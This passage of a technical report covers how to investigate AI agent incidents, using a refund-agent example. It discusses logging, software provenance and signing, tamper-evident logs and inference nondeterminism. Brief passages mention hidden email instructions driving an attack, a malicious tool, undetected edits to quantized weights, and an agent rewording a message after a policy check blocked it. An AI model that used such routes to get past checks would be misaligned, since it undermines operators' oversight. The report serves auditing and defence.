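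The memory entry matters more now that agents change more of themselves. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that use their experience to update their notes, tool definitions, skills or workflows. The developer's files may describe only the starting point of such an agent. The paper also distinguishes information an agent has stored from information that can influence what it does next. The shop's record should therefore include a copy of the whole memory and show which notes the scaffolding loaded for this run.

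Some entries will stay unknown, and the record should mark them as such. The shop cannot see which rollout group its provider had put it in, so it writes "not disclosed". A blank could mean that no rollout was under way, that nobody asked or that the logging failed. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for agent runs that logs its own failures in a separate file, including events it dropped under heavy load. By default, the recorder lets an agent keep running when logging fails, so this file may be the only sign that a transcript is incomplete.

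Even a complete version record shows only what the operator says it ran. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to supply verifiable, timestamped evidence that ties an observed behaviour to a particular model version, configuration and set of retrieved data. An investigator with only black-box access cannot currently produce that evidence alone.

### The context as the model received it

A prompt template is text a developer writes with gaps for the scaffolding to fill, so two runs that use the same template can give the model very different information.

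Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days, and its template includes the sentence "The customer placed this order on {order date}." The customer ordered on 3 January 2026, 59 days before the refund. Version 3 of the refund tool would have written the date as "3 January 2026". Version 4 writes it as "03/01/2026", which an American reader would take to mean 1 March, two days before the refund. If the model interpreted it that way, it would have treated the order as well within the limit.

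An investigator would see nothing wrong with the template or the order in the database, because the ambiguous date appears only in the context that the scaffolding assembled. The date would be only a possible cause, since the model might have read it correctly and approved the refund for another reason, but without the saved context nobody would know to test that possibility.

The scaffolding may also remove text. Comparing the contexts from two successive requests could have revealed the Claude Code bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning, but a saved system prompt would not have. In a long conversation with the shop's agent, the scaffolding may have removed the message in which the customer mentioned when the parcel arrived.

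Investigators need the context for every request in a run, since a mistake may enter long before it causes harm. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an outdated memory record at step 3, which leads to a failure at step 18. To trace the failure to its origin, an investigator can look for the first context that contains the outdated record. The last context alone may show only the record's effects.

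The shop should save the context just before it leaves the shop's machines, after the scaffolding has filled the template and trimmed the history. This copy may still be incomplete because, as with Codex, the provider's server may add a system message that the shop does not have. The full text may therefore exist only at the provider.

### What standard telemetry records

Many companies already collect telemetry, the routine measurements that programs send out as they run. OpenTelemetry is an open standard that gives these measurements common names. It divides a program's work into spans, each of which records one operation, with its start and end times and a set of named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out the fields for model and tool calls. In the spring of 2026, they fell into these levels:

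| Level | For a model call | For a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, provider | None specific to the tool |
| Required in some circumstances | Requested model, conversation identifier, seed, error type | Error type |
| Recommended | Responding model, temperature, token counts, response identifier | Tool name, description, call identifier |
| Only if the operator opts in | System instructions, messages in and out, tool definitions | Arguments and results |
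| No field listed | Policy version, memory snapshot, rollout group | Tool version |

If the shop had used these conventions with the recommended fields but without opting in to recording content, its trace would show that the agent called the refund tool on 3 March. The trace would not show the refund amount, because it is one of the call's arguments, or the order date, because it is in a result. The trace could contain both the model alias the shop requested and the dated name of the model that answered, but some software may leave out the dated name because it is only recommended.

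The recorded provider may also be wrong. Several companies offer models through interfaces that imitate OpenAI's, and the recording software may not be able to tell them apart. OpenTelemetry therefore suggests checking the model names and the server address.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds a name, an identifier and a version for the whole agent, when these are available. The shop could put its scaffolding commit in the version field. A version such as "1.0.0" would be of little use if nobody updated it when the prompt changed.

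The conventions have also been changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists additions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including tool-call details, MCP fields and counts of reasoning tokens. Release 1.37 also renamed the provider field. Programs that used older conventions still use the old names by default, so searching only for the new name could miss part of an agent's history. According to TrueFoundry (2026), an AI software company, the conventions have since moved to their own repository, which had no official release as of 21 August 2026.

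Shared field names let different programs exchange records, but those records can show that a model call took place without containing enough data to reconstruct what it changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point and recommends adding fields for the version of the application's state, effects on outside systems, and hashes of large content stored elsewhere. The operator would have to document these extra fields because outside investigators couldn't otherwise interpret them.

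Records also often omit what happened between the logged actions. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the message and then gets a person's approval. A log of completed actions would show only one approved email. An investigator would not learn that the policy had blocked an earlier version, or whether the person who approved the second knew about the first. According to the paper, current traces rarely identify retries, approvals and handovers between agents as separate stages.

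More detailed recording can introduce errors. NovaFabric logs both the calls that an agent's code makes and the network requests that carry them. One call can require several network requests, for example when the first attempt fails. Records made before version 0.105 could therefore contain a doubled count of model calls. Cryptographic sealing can show that nobody altered a log, but not that the log was correct when it was sealed. Because sealing preserves the wrong count, Seyedkazemi Ardebili advises recalculating it from the underlying records.

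### Storage, retention and privacy

OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts, messages and tool results by default because they are often large and sensitive. An operator who wants them can record them in the telemetry itself, or store them separately and keep only a reference in the telemetry. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data. With separate storage, the operator can let engineers see how long a request took without letting them read the customer's messages.

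Saving every context in full is wasteful because each one repeats most of the one before. If the first context has *c* tokens, each later one adds *a* tokens and the run makes *n* requests, the contexts total *nc* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. For example, a run of 200 requests that begins with 10,000 tokens and adds 1,000 each time produces contexts totalling 21.9 million tokens. The last context has only 209,000 tokens and contains all the others. At roughly four bytes per token, saving every context takes about 88 megabytes, while saving only the last takes less than one.

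The shop can avoid nearly all of this repetition by saving each piece of text once and keeping an ordered list of the pieces in each request. When the scaffolding shortens the history, the next list leaves out the dropped pieces and adds the new summary. Images and large documents would still take up room, but storage space is unlikely to be the main objection for a text-based refund agent.

Privacy is a stronger reason to keep less. Complete logs contain customers' names, complaints and order histories, and sometimes passwords they pasted into a chat. A thief who broke into the log store could read every conversation, including the many that will never be part of an incident. Access rules reduce this risk but can slow an investigation, as Anthropic's did when its engineers looked into the 2025 routing fault.

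Automatic redaction removes only some sensitive data. NovaFabric searches its records for secrets before saving them, but its documented gaps include passwords, several kinds of access key and personal data in general. It also stores full model requests and responses even at its "minimal" setting, contrary to its design goal, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns operators to treat it as a system that stores prompts. Redaction may also remove evidence. A filter that masked dates would hide the ambiguous "03/01/2026", and one that removed email text could delete the hidden instruction behind an attack.

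Many providers delete content after a fixed period. Under the terms that Ezell and colleagues cited in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. With a 30-day limit, the provider would delete the content of the refund request on 2 April, nine days after the investigation opened, so the shop would be too late if it took two weeks to decide whom to ask.

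Some approved customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not normally store their content. This protects their data from a breach or misuse at the provider, which may be essential for a hospital or law firm. Customers can still keep their own logs, but if they do not, an investigator may have no copy of the context. Even if they keep logs, there is no provider copy to compare them with, and any text added on the provider's server may be lost. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in these cases, but suggest that strict eligibility rules could reduce some incidents, such as misuse.

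They recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, and for longer if an investigation needs them. They would also allow longer storage for agents that do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or making purchases. There is a good case for keeping a refund agent's logs longer, since a customer or an auditor may not question a payment until months later.

The shop can keep different records for different lengths of time. Most of the version record is names, numbers and hashes, with little about the customer, so the shop could keep it for years. It could delete contexts, memory copies and tool results after a few months unless someone had reported a problem. If a complaint about the $400 arrived after that, the shop would still know which model, tool and policy were in force, but would no longer have the order date as the model read it. Some operators will also be legally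 required to keep certain logs for a minimum period.

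## Signed software origins and tamper-evident logs

The shop's version record for 3 March lists "refund tool, version 4". An outsider has to trust the shop that this entry is accurate, and the shop has to trust the vendor about what version 4 contains. Software companies have developed ways to check such claims, mainly to catch attackers who tamper with programs before they reach users. Investigators can use the same methods to trace a tool to its source code, or to check whether anyone has rewritten a log since an incident.

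### From source code to a verified file

Provenance is evidence of where a piece of software, a model or a dataset came from and how its makers produced it. For the refund tool, the process could work like this:

1. The vendor's build system takes one saved state of the source code and turns it into a package that the shop can install. Engineers call the product of a build an artefact.
2. The build system computes the artefact's hash.
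3. It writes a statement linking that hash to the source code and the build process, then signs the statement with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one.
4. The vendor publishes the artefact with the signed statement, which is an attestation.
5. Before installing the package, the shop computes the hash of its own copy, compares it with the hash in the attestation and checks the signature. It also checks that the signer, source and build process are the ones it expects.

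Without that last check, the shop would accept a package that an attacker had built and signed with their own key.

The in-toto project provides a common format for attestations. The fields below follow an implementation documented on Docs.rs, and the values for the refund tool are invented.

| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Identifies the format | in-toto Statement, version 1 |
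| Subject | Names the artefact and gives its hash | `refund-tool-4`, hash `5d1e…` |
| Predicate type | Identifies the kind of claim | SLSA provenance, version 1 |
| Predicate | Contains the claim | Source commit `77ac0f`, build instructions, name of the build service |

With this attestation, an investigator on 24 March could match the hash of the installed tool to commit `77ac0f` and read the code that formats order dates. The vendor had moved to version 5 by then, so this would work only if the vendor still had the old commit. The attestation would not show whether anyone had tested the new date format.

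The foundation that hosts in-toto gave the project its highest maturity rating in April 2025 (CNCF, 2025), but the project still describes its attestation framework as under development.

Attacks on build systems were a major reason for this work. A 2026 talk on in-toto at KubeCon India cites SolarWinds as an example. In that attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code while the company was building its software, so customers received it in updates with valid SolarWinds signatures. A US executive order in May 2021 led to new security requirements for companies that sell software to the federal government.

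### SLSA levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") grades how well a project protects its software from tampering. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels for the build process:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | Provenance exists | Helps catch mistakes, but is trivial to forge |
| L2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | Prevents tampering after the build |
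| L3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys away from the build steps | Prevents tampering during the build, including by insiders |

The SolarWinds attackers tampered with the software during the build, which only L3 is meant to prevent.

Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification, released in November 2025, added a separate set of levels for source code (SLSA, 2025). Smith (2025) summarises them in *Supply Chain Robots, Electric Sheep, and SLSA*. At Source L1, the project keeps its code under version control. L2 adds tamper-resistant evidence of each change, created when the change is made. L3 requires continuously enforced rules for important branches of the code, and L4 requires two trusted people to review every change. A project can reach a high source level and still have a weak build process, or the reverse.

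SLSA's *Current activities* lists two more sets of levels that are still drafts. One covers the machines that run builds, and the other covers dependencies, the outside packages that a program includes. The dependency set would record where each package came from and which checks the organisation applied before accepting it. Agents' tools often include many packages, so these records could help an investigator find a harmful change several suppliers away from the operator.

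### Sigstore and its public log

Developers who sign software with a long-lived private key may lose it or have it stolen. With Sigstore, an open-source signing project, the developer instead logs in with an existing account, and a service called Fulcio issues a certificate that connects the signature to that identity. Sigstore's *Cosign 2.0 Released!* explains that, by default, the signing program also uploads the signature to a public log called Rekor.

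According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, the log prevents anyone from hiding a signature they have made. If a thief used the vendor's account to sign a fake refund tool, the signature would appear in the log. The log would not block the fake tool, so the vendor would have to monitor the log to notice the signature.

Sigstore has been moving users to a redesigned log, which became generally available in October 2025. The original log is in maintenance mode, and Sigstore promised a year's notice before closing it to new entries. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the new log has no search index and does not store attestations, which affects what investigators can find later. When a developer uploads a signature, the log returns a short proof that the entry is present, and Sigstore advises keeping this proof with the software. The log no longer supplies signed timestamps, so signing programs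 get them from a separate service.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a structured list of a program's components, usually with their versions and licences. When someone finds a flaw in a component, companies can search their lists to see which of their programs contain it. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX, and both have begun adding fields for AI.

An AI bill of materials may also include the model's training datasets, settings, intended uses and known limitations. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested how much of this information they could obtain from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They ran a generator from OWASP, a software security organisation, on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator produced a CycloneDX file from what it could collect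 on each model's page and scored the file's completeness. The mean score was 54.31 out of 100.

| Category | Points available | Mean coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% |
| Model-card documentation | 30 | 19.51% |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% |

With these weights, the means add up to about 57 points, and penalties for missing fields account for the rest of the difference. The score overstates the quality of the documentation because the generator itself fills in some required fields, such as the format's version number. Nearly every file described the model, but only 211 descriptions had any substance. About 39% of the files listed a dataset. If someone discovered malicious examples in a dataset, a search of these files would miss models whose publishers had not declared using the dataset.

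These results measure what one program could extract from public pages. Publishers had not issued the files, so some of the gaps may come from the program. Metadata coverage was almost exactly 40% for every model because three of the five fields were nearly always empty, which suggests that the program rarely looked for them or could not recognise them.

Publishers could record more by creating the bill of materials while they train the model. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a system that does this and produces a signed bill containing hashes and details of the training environment. For the refund agent, the bill would also have to cover the scaffolding, tools and prompt. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports that the recorder NovaFabric has an experimental feature that exports a bill for a recorded run in CycloneDX 1.7.

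### Signing a model

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and its partners have extended software signing to models. A model usually consists of many files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing program computes a hash for each file and lists the hashes in a manifest. The publisher then signs the manifest. To verify a downloaded copy, the user's program checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. Publishers can sign through Sigstore or with their own certificates or keys.

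NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF reports that it has also worked with Google to integrate signing into Kaggle, a site for sharing models. Users are further behind, since enforcing signature checks when servers download a model remains a manual task, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). An operator might therefore run a signed model for months without checking the signature.

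The shop cannot make these checks because the provider hosts the model. The provider may have signed the weights internally, but the signature would not show which model answered on 3 March.

A signature also stops applying when someone changes the weights. Further training, compression and the removal of unneeded weights each require new hashes and a new signature. This affects many people who run models on their own computers, because they use quantized copies, which store each weight with fewer bits to save memory. People unconnected to the model's developer often make these copies.

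Such a person can sign the copy, but the signature shows only who made it. A dishonest person could alter the model's behaviour and still produce a valid signature for the altered file. To check the copy against the original, an independent party needs to repeat the quantization and get an identical file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether this was possible for popular models in GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. Of the 200 most-downloaded repositories in August 2026, 198 had suitable files. None of them recorded the full build environment, although 19 named the release of the program that did the quantizing.

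The two researchers then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories that published their full-precision weights and calibration data. Using only the published details and the program's standard settings, they reproduced one. The published details omitted the level of precision used for each part of the model, which the researchers could read from the finished file, and a compiler setting that affects how the processor rounds numbers. After supplying both, they reproduced seven of the eight files bit for bit on an ordinary PC processor.

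Rounding differences can change a model's weights, so a mismatch does not prove tampering. Liu and Tsai tested whether statistics could distinguish these harmless differences from malicious ones. Their method detected changes scattered evenly through the file once there were enough of them, but it missed a targeted edit. They recommend that whoever quantizes a model sign a manifest of every input and the build environment, so others can repeat the process exactly. An exact match would still not protect against malicious original weights.

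### Rebuilding a model from its source

Quantization is a short, well-defined step compared with training. In ordinary software, independent parties can often check the whole path from source code to finished program. A build is reproducible if anyone can repeat it from the same source and tools and get a bit-for-bit identical file. Liu and Tsai cite continuous tests in which more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, were reproducible.

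Training has many more inputs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists the code, data, settings, random numbers, software libraries and hardware that determine a model's weights. Even random numbers generated from the same seed may come out in a different order if the work is divided differently among machines. Developers may also be unable to share their training data because it is copyrighted or contains personal information. Without all of these inputs, a person can't confirm that the published weights came from the claimed training process.

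To make training verifiable, Hatta proposes that developers record every input and make the process repeatable. Independent organisations would then repeat it and publish hashes of their results. *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models* (2022), which Hatta cites, describes how researchers exactly reproduced seven models. But Hatta considers fully reproducing a trillion-parameter model too expensive to demand of most developers at 2026 prices. He suggests starting with small models and letting outside organisations repeat only part of the training of larger ones.

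An investigator would learn less from even an exact rebuild of a model than from one of ordinary software. In the refund tool's source code, an investigator can read the line that writes dates as "03/01/2026", but no comparable line in a model's training code or weights explains why it approved a refund. A signature identifies the released weights but doesn't show how they behave. A signature on the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have been valid, because OpenAI did release that update.

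### Signed prompts and policies, hashed tool descriptions

Prompts and policies are easier to handle than weights because they are usually short text files that people can read and compare. If the shop had kept its system prompt and approval limits under SLSA's Source L4 controls, two people would have had to review the rise from $100 to $500 on 2 March, and the shop would have tamper-resistant evidence of who they were. That evidence would help establish responsibility for the change as well as its date.

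A valid signature on a file doesn't show that the agent used that file. In July 2025, by xAI's account, other code was supplying Grok with old instructions, and a signature on its published prompt would still have been valid. The scaffolding should therefore check the prompt against the signed file just before sending the prompt to the model.

Signed policies have the same weakness. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes NovaFabric, which can sign the rules that govern actions such as exporting evidence but relies on a separate program, OPA, to apply them. If OPA is missing, NovaFabric prints a warning and allows almost every request. An investigator who found a correctly signed policy would still need evidence that OPA had been running.

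Two-person approval depends on knowing that the approvers are different people. Before version 0.107, NovaFabric created a signing key for any new name, so one person could approve their own change to a protected label by entering a second name. It now accepts only keys that the operator has already assigned to named people.

An operator can save a hash of each tool description when someone approves it, then compare hashes every time the agent connects. A mismatch would trigger the alert that the MCP clients of March 2026 lacked. The program should put each description into a standard form before hashing it, because a server may send the same fields in a different order, which would change the hash. NovaFabric uses RFC 8785, a published standard for this, when it hashes approval documents. Developers often revise their tools, so staff may see many harmless alerts and begin to approve changes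 without reading them.

A hash of a tool's description doesn't cover the tool's code. The malicious line of code in postmark-mcp, for example, required no change to the description. If a tool runs on the operator's machine, the operator can hash its code too. If it runs on a remote server, the operator can compare descriptions and test the tool's behaviour, but can't see which code is running.

### Hash chains

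The methods described so far protect files that should stay the same after release. A log keeps growing, and its owner may have a motive to edit it after an incident. In a hash chain, the hash for each record also covers the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *record*ᵢ)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, the symbol ‖ means that the program joins two pieces of data, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. The refund might produce this log:

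| *i* | Record | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer asks for a refund | *h*₁ = H(*h*₀ ‖ *record*₁) |
| 2 | Tool returns the order | *h*₂ = H(*h*₁ ‖ *record*₂) |
| 3 | Agent requests a refund of $400 | *h*₃ = H(*h*₂ ‖ *record*₃) |
| 4 | Tool confirms the payment | *h*₄ = H(*h*₃ ‖ *record*₄) |

If someone changes "$400" to "$40" in record 3, an investigator who recomputes *h*₃ will get a different value from the stored one. Removing record 2 or swapping it with record 3 will also break the chain.

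A person who controls the whole log can still alter it and keep the chain valid. They can change record 3 and then recompute *h*₃, *h*₄ and every later hash. They can also delete the newest records, since a shorter chain is still valid. To guard against this, the shop could send its latest hash to an outside party every day. If that party had received *h*₄ on the evening of 3 March, the shop could not later change any of the four records without producing a different *h*₄.

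NovaFabric records policy decisions, approvals and deletions in a hash chain. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports that since version 0.107, programs have had to take turns writing to the chain. Otherwise, two programs could attach records to the same earlier hash and split the chain.

### Merkle trees

To check one old record in a hash chain against the latest hash, a verifier needs data from every record after it. A Merkle tree makes this much cheaper. The program first hashes each record, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash remains. That last hash is the root, and it depends on every record in the tree. Public logs of website certificates use the following formulas, from a standard called RFC 6962:

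leaf = H(0x00 ‖ *record*)

parent = H(0x01 ‖ *left* ‖ *right*)

The different first bytes keep anyone from presenting a pair of hashes as a record. With four records *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the root is the parent of two hashes, one covering *a* and *b* and the other covering *c* and *d*. To prove that *c* is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of *d* and the hash covering *a* and *b*. The verifier hashes *c*, combines the result with the hash of *d*, combines that with the hash covering *a* and *b*, and compares the final value with the root.

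Each added hash doubles the number of records that a proof can cover, so a proof for a log of *n* records needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ hashes, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a million records, that is 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes. The shop could use such a proof to show a regulator the refund record without handing over other customers' conversations. It should add random data to each record before hashing it, because someone could otherwise guess a short, predictable record and confirm the guess from its hash.

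A similar proof, called a consistency proof, shows that a newer log begins with exactly the same records as an older one. An investigator who had the root from 3 March could use such a proof to check that the shop had only added records since then.

Small design choices can weaken these guarantees. Older NovaFabric logs duplicated the last hash at any level of the tree with an odd number of hashes, so a log containing *a*, *b*, *c* had the same root as one containing *a*, *b*, *c*, *c*. In logs created since version 0.106, the root also depends on the number of records.

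Checking the whole log for changes takes longer than verifying one record, which needs only a short proof. NovaFabric checks the whole log by recomputing the root from every stored hash. This takes about 1.4 seconds for a million records, or 1.9 seconds including the time to read them from a database. Seyedkazemi Ardebili withdrew an earlier target of 200 milliseconds, which no release had met, and recommends running the full check as a scheduled audit.

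### Dishonest operators

A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of a log and show one to a regulator and the other to a customer. Each version would have its own root and valid proofs. The regulator and customer could detect this by comparing roots or by relying on witnesses, which are outside parties that check that a log has only grown and then sign its root. When Sigstore announced the launch of its new public log, it planned to build witnessing into it. NovaFabric can store a proof with each recorded run, but without an outside witness or a trusted copy of the root, the proof shows only that the run's records agree with one another.

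| What the operator does | Log with no outside copy | Log whose hashes outsiders hold and compare |
|---|---|---|
| Edits an old record and nothing else | Detectable | Detectable |
| Edits a record and recomputes all later hashes | Undetectable | Detectable if outsiders received a hash that covers the original |
| Deletes the newest records | Undetectable | Detectable if outsiders received a hash that covers them |
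| Shows different people different logs | Undetectable | Detectable |
| Never records an event | Undetectable | Undetectable from the log alone |
| Records something false | Undetectable | Undetectable from the log alone |

Trusted timestamps can help reveal that a record was written late. A timestamp service signs a hash of the record together with the current time, which shows that the record existed by then. If the shop invented a record on 24 March and dated it 3 March, an honest service would stamp it 24 March. But anyone can set up a service and sign whatever time they like, so NovaFabric labels a timestamp "unanchored" until the person checking it supplies the certificate of a service they trust.

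Finding an omission or a falsehood in the log requires evidence from outside it. The payment company should have its own record of the $400, which would reveal a missing or altered refund entry. The customer may have saved the conversation. But if the shop's filter blocked a refund attempt, the attempt would leave no trace outside the shop.

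## Why the same agent run does not repeat exactly

Even if the shop had kept a full version record and the provider restored the model from 3 March, the agent might still refuse the refund this time when given the saved context and the same settings. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) group the possible causes by the layer where they arise, from the choice of each token to the replies of outside services. A setting that controls one layer usually does not prevent variation in the others.

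### Addition that depends on order

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, gives the example of a format with three digits. The sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the computer has to store it as 1,250. Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change the result:

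(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros. In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 1e20, so the computer loses it before the subtraction. Thinking Machines Lab also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the exact total of zero.

### How other customers' requests change the answer

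A model adds up long lists of numbers to produce each token, usually on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. For an input of a given size, the programs that generate text normally add these numbers in a fixed order. Thinking Machines Lab considers it mostly wrong to explain a model's varying answers, as is common, by parts of the chip finishing in an unpredictable order. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

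The size of the input depends on how busy the server is, because servers process many customers' requests in one batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a two-processor chip that must add *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for one request. If the request is alone, the processors share the work and compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If three more requests arrive, each processor takes whole requests and adds the numbers in sequence, giving ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. The two results can differ in their last digits.

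The customer cannot see or control the other requests in the batch, so these differences look random. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models on their own machine, with the software set to always choose the most probable token. When they sent requests one at a time, 20 identical requests produced identical text in all 12 test conditions. With other traffic on the server, identical requests produced more than one answer in four of the 12 conditions.

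A difference in the last digits matters when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, so the software picked "have" instead, and the rest of the answer followed from that word.

To measure the effect on a large model, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

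### Removing the noise, and what it costs

A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU. A batch-invariant kernel always splits up the numbers and adds them in the same way, so a request gets the same result whatever else is in the batch. After Thinking Machines Lab switched to such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The fixed method is slower because the kernel can no longer choose the fastest way to divide each batch. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds normally and 55 seconds with the new kernels. The company reduced this to 42 seconds by improving one of the kernels. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models, soon adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of about 34%. In 50 trials, SGLang's normal mode produced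 up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while its deterministic mode produced one. LMSYS recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

One request that needs a repeatable answer can slow down the others in its batch. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together on SGLang. When one of them required deterministic output, the speed of the whole batch fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their own system generates tokens by the fast method and then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size. If a token does not match, the system returns to the last one that did and continues from there. More than half of requests needed no correction, and requests that do not need determinism skip the check. With a system like this, the shop could require repeatable answers from its refund agent but not from a program that writes product descriptions.

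Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and control the batch size instead. Their system processes each prompt alone, then pads every later batch to the same size with dummy entries. It handled 15% to 324% more work in a given time than batch-invariant methods. It guarantees repeatable output only when the weights, settings, hardware and software are the same and the model is divided among the chips in the same way. The shop cannot see the provider's hardware, so its version record has no entry for it.

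These methods also cannot recover the result of a run that did not use them. If the provider turned on a deterministic mode on 24 March, the shop would get the same response every time. That response might still differ from the one on 3 March, because the original run added its numbers in an order that depended on that afternoon's traffic.

### Precision, hardware and close calls

Yuan and colleagues tested four models on mathematics and programming problems, with the models set to always choose the most probable token. They used 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Many companies run models in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps two or three significant decimal digits, compared with about seven in the 32-bit format FP32. On one mathematics test, a small reasoning model's answers diverged across configurations on more than 90% of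 problems in BF16 and on 2.2% in FP32.

These differences affected accuracy and answer length as well as wording. On a 30-problem competition test in BF16, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the 12 configurations, and the length of its answers had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. In FP32 both figures were zero. Two models that did not write out long reasoning varied much less, with standard deviations in accuracy below two points.

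FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues stored the weights in 16 bits and did the calculations in 32. Fewer than 3.4% of answers then diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with FP32 throughout.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities of tokens rather than the finished text. They ran four models on three NVIDIA chips and one from Huawei, repeating each test 50 times. Rounding noise had a noticeable effect on tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, and very little on those near 0 or 1. The cause is the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, whose scores are *z*₁ and *z*₂, the probability of the first is:

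*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*z*₁ − *z*₂))

If noise changes the difference between the scores by a small amount δ, the probability changes by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ. For δ = 0.02, a probability of 0.5 changes by 0.005, while a probability of 0.99 changes by only 0.0002.

The two studies had conflicting results on what increases variation. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches, and small differences between types of GPU. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, and almost no difference between types of GPU. Their experiments differed in that Yuan's team spread each model over several GPUs and Fu's used one. An investigator therefore can't assume that a response is more repeatable because it came from a lightly loaded server, where batches are usually smaller.

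Fu and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities from a single run could show how vulnerable it was to noise. If the shop's provider returned these probabilities and the token that began the refund had a probability of 0.99, rounding at that token would be unlikely to have caused the refund. The shop would still need to check the earlier reasoning, where a token chosen by a narrower margin might already have led to the refund.

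### Sampling, temperature and seeds

In addition to the unintended rounding noise from servers, most agents deliberately choose tokens at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all possible tokens. At temperature zero, the software takes the token with the highest score.

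Suppose the refund decision came down to one token, and at temperature 1 the model gave "refund" a probability of 70% and "refuse" 30%. Other temperatures would change the odds as follows:

| Temperature | Refund | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 23% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% |

The shop's agent ran at temperature 0.7 with no seed, so it would refuse the refund in nearly a quarter of repeats even if the arithmetic were perfect and the context identical.

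A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers behind these choices, but Hydari and Iqbal explain that a seeded model call repeats exactly only if the weights, context, method of choosing tokens and numerical environment also stay the same. Rounding noise alone can change the output, even with the same seed. Suppose the software picks "refund" whenever its random number is below 0.7700, and the seed produces 0.7699. If noise lowers the boundary to 0.7698, the same seed leads to "refuse".

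Batching can also change which random number a request receives. LMSYS fixed this in SGLang by generating each request's random numbers from its own seed, so the same input and seed give the same token even above temperature zero. Customers of hosted models depend on what the provider offers. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues note in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) that OpenAI introduced a seed setting but promised only "mostly consistent" results.

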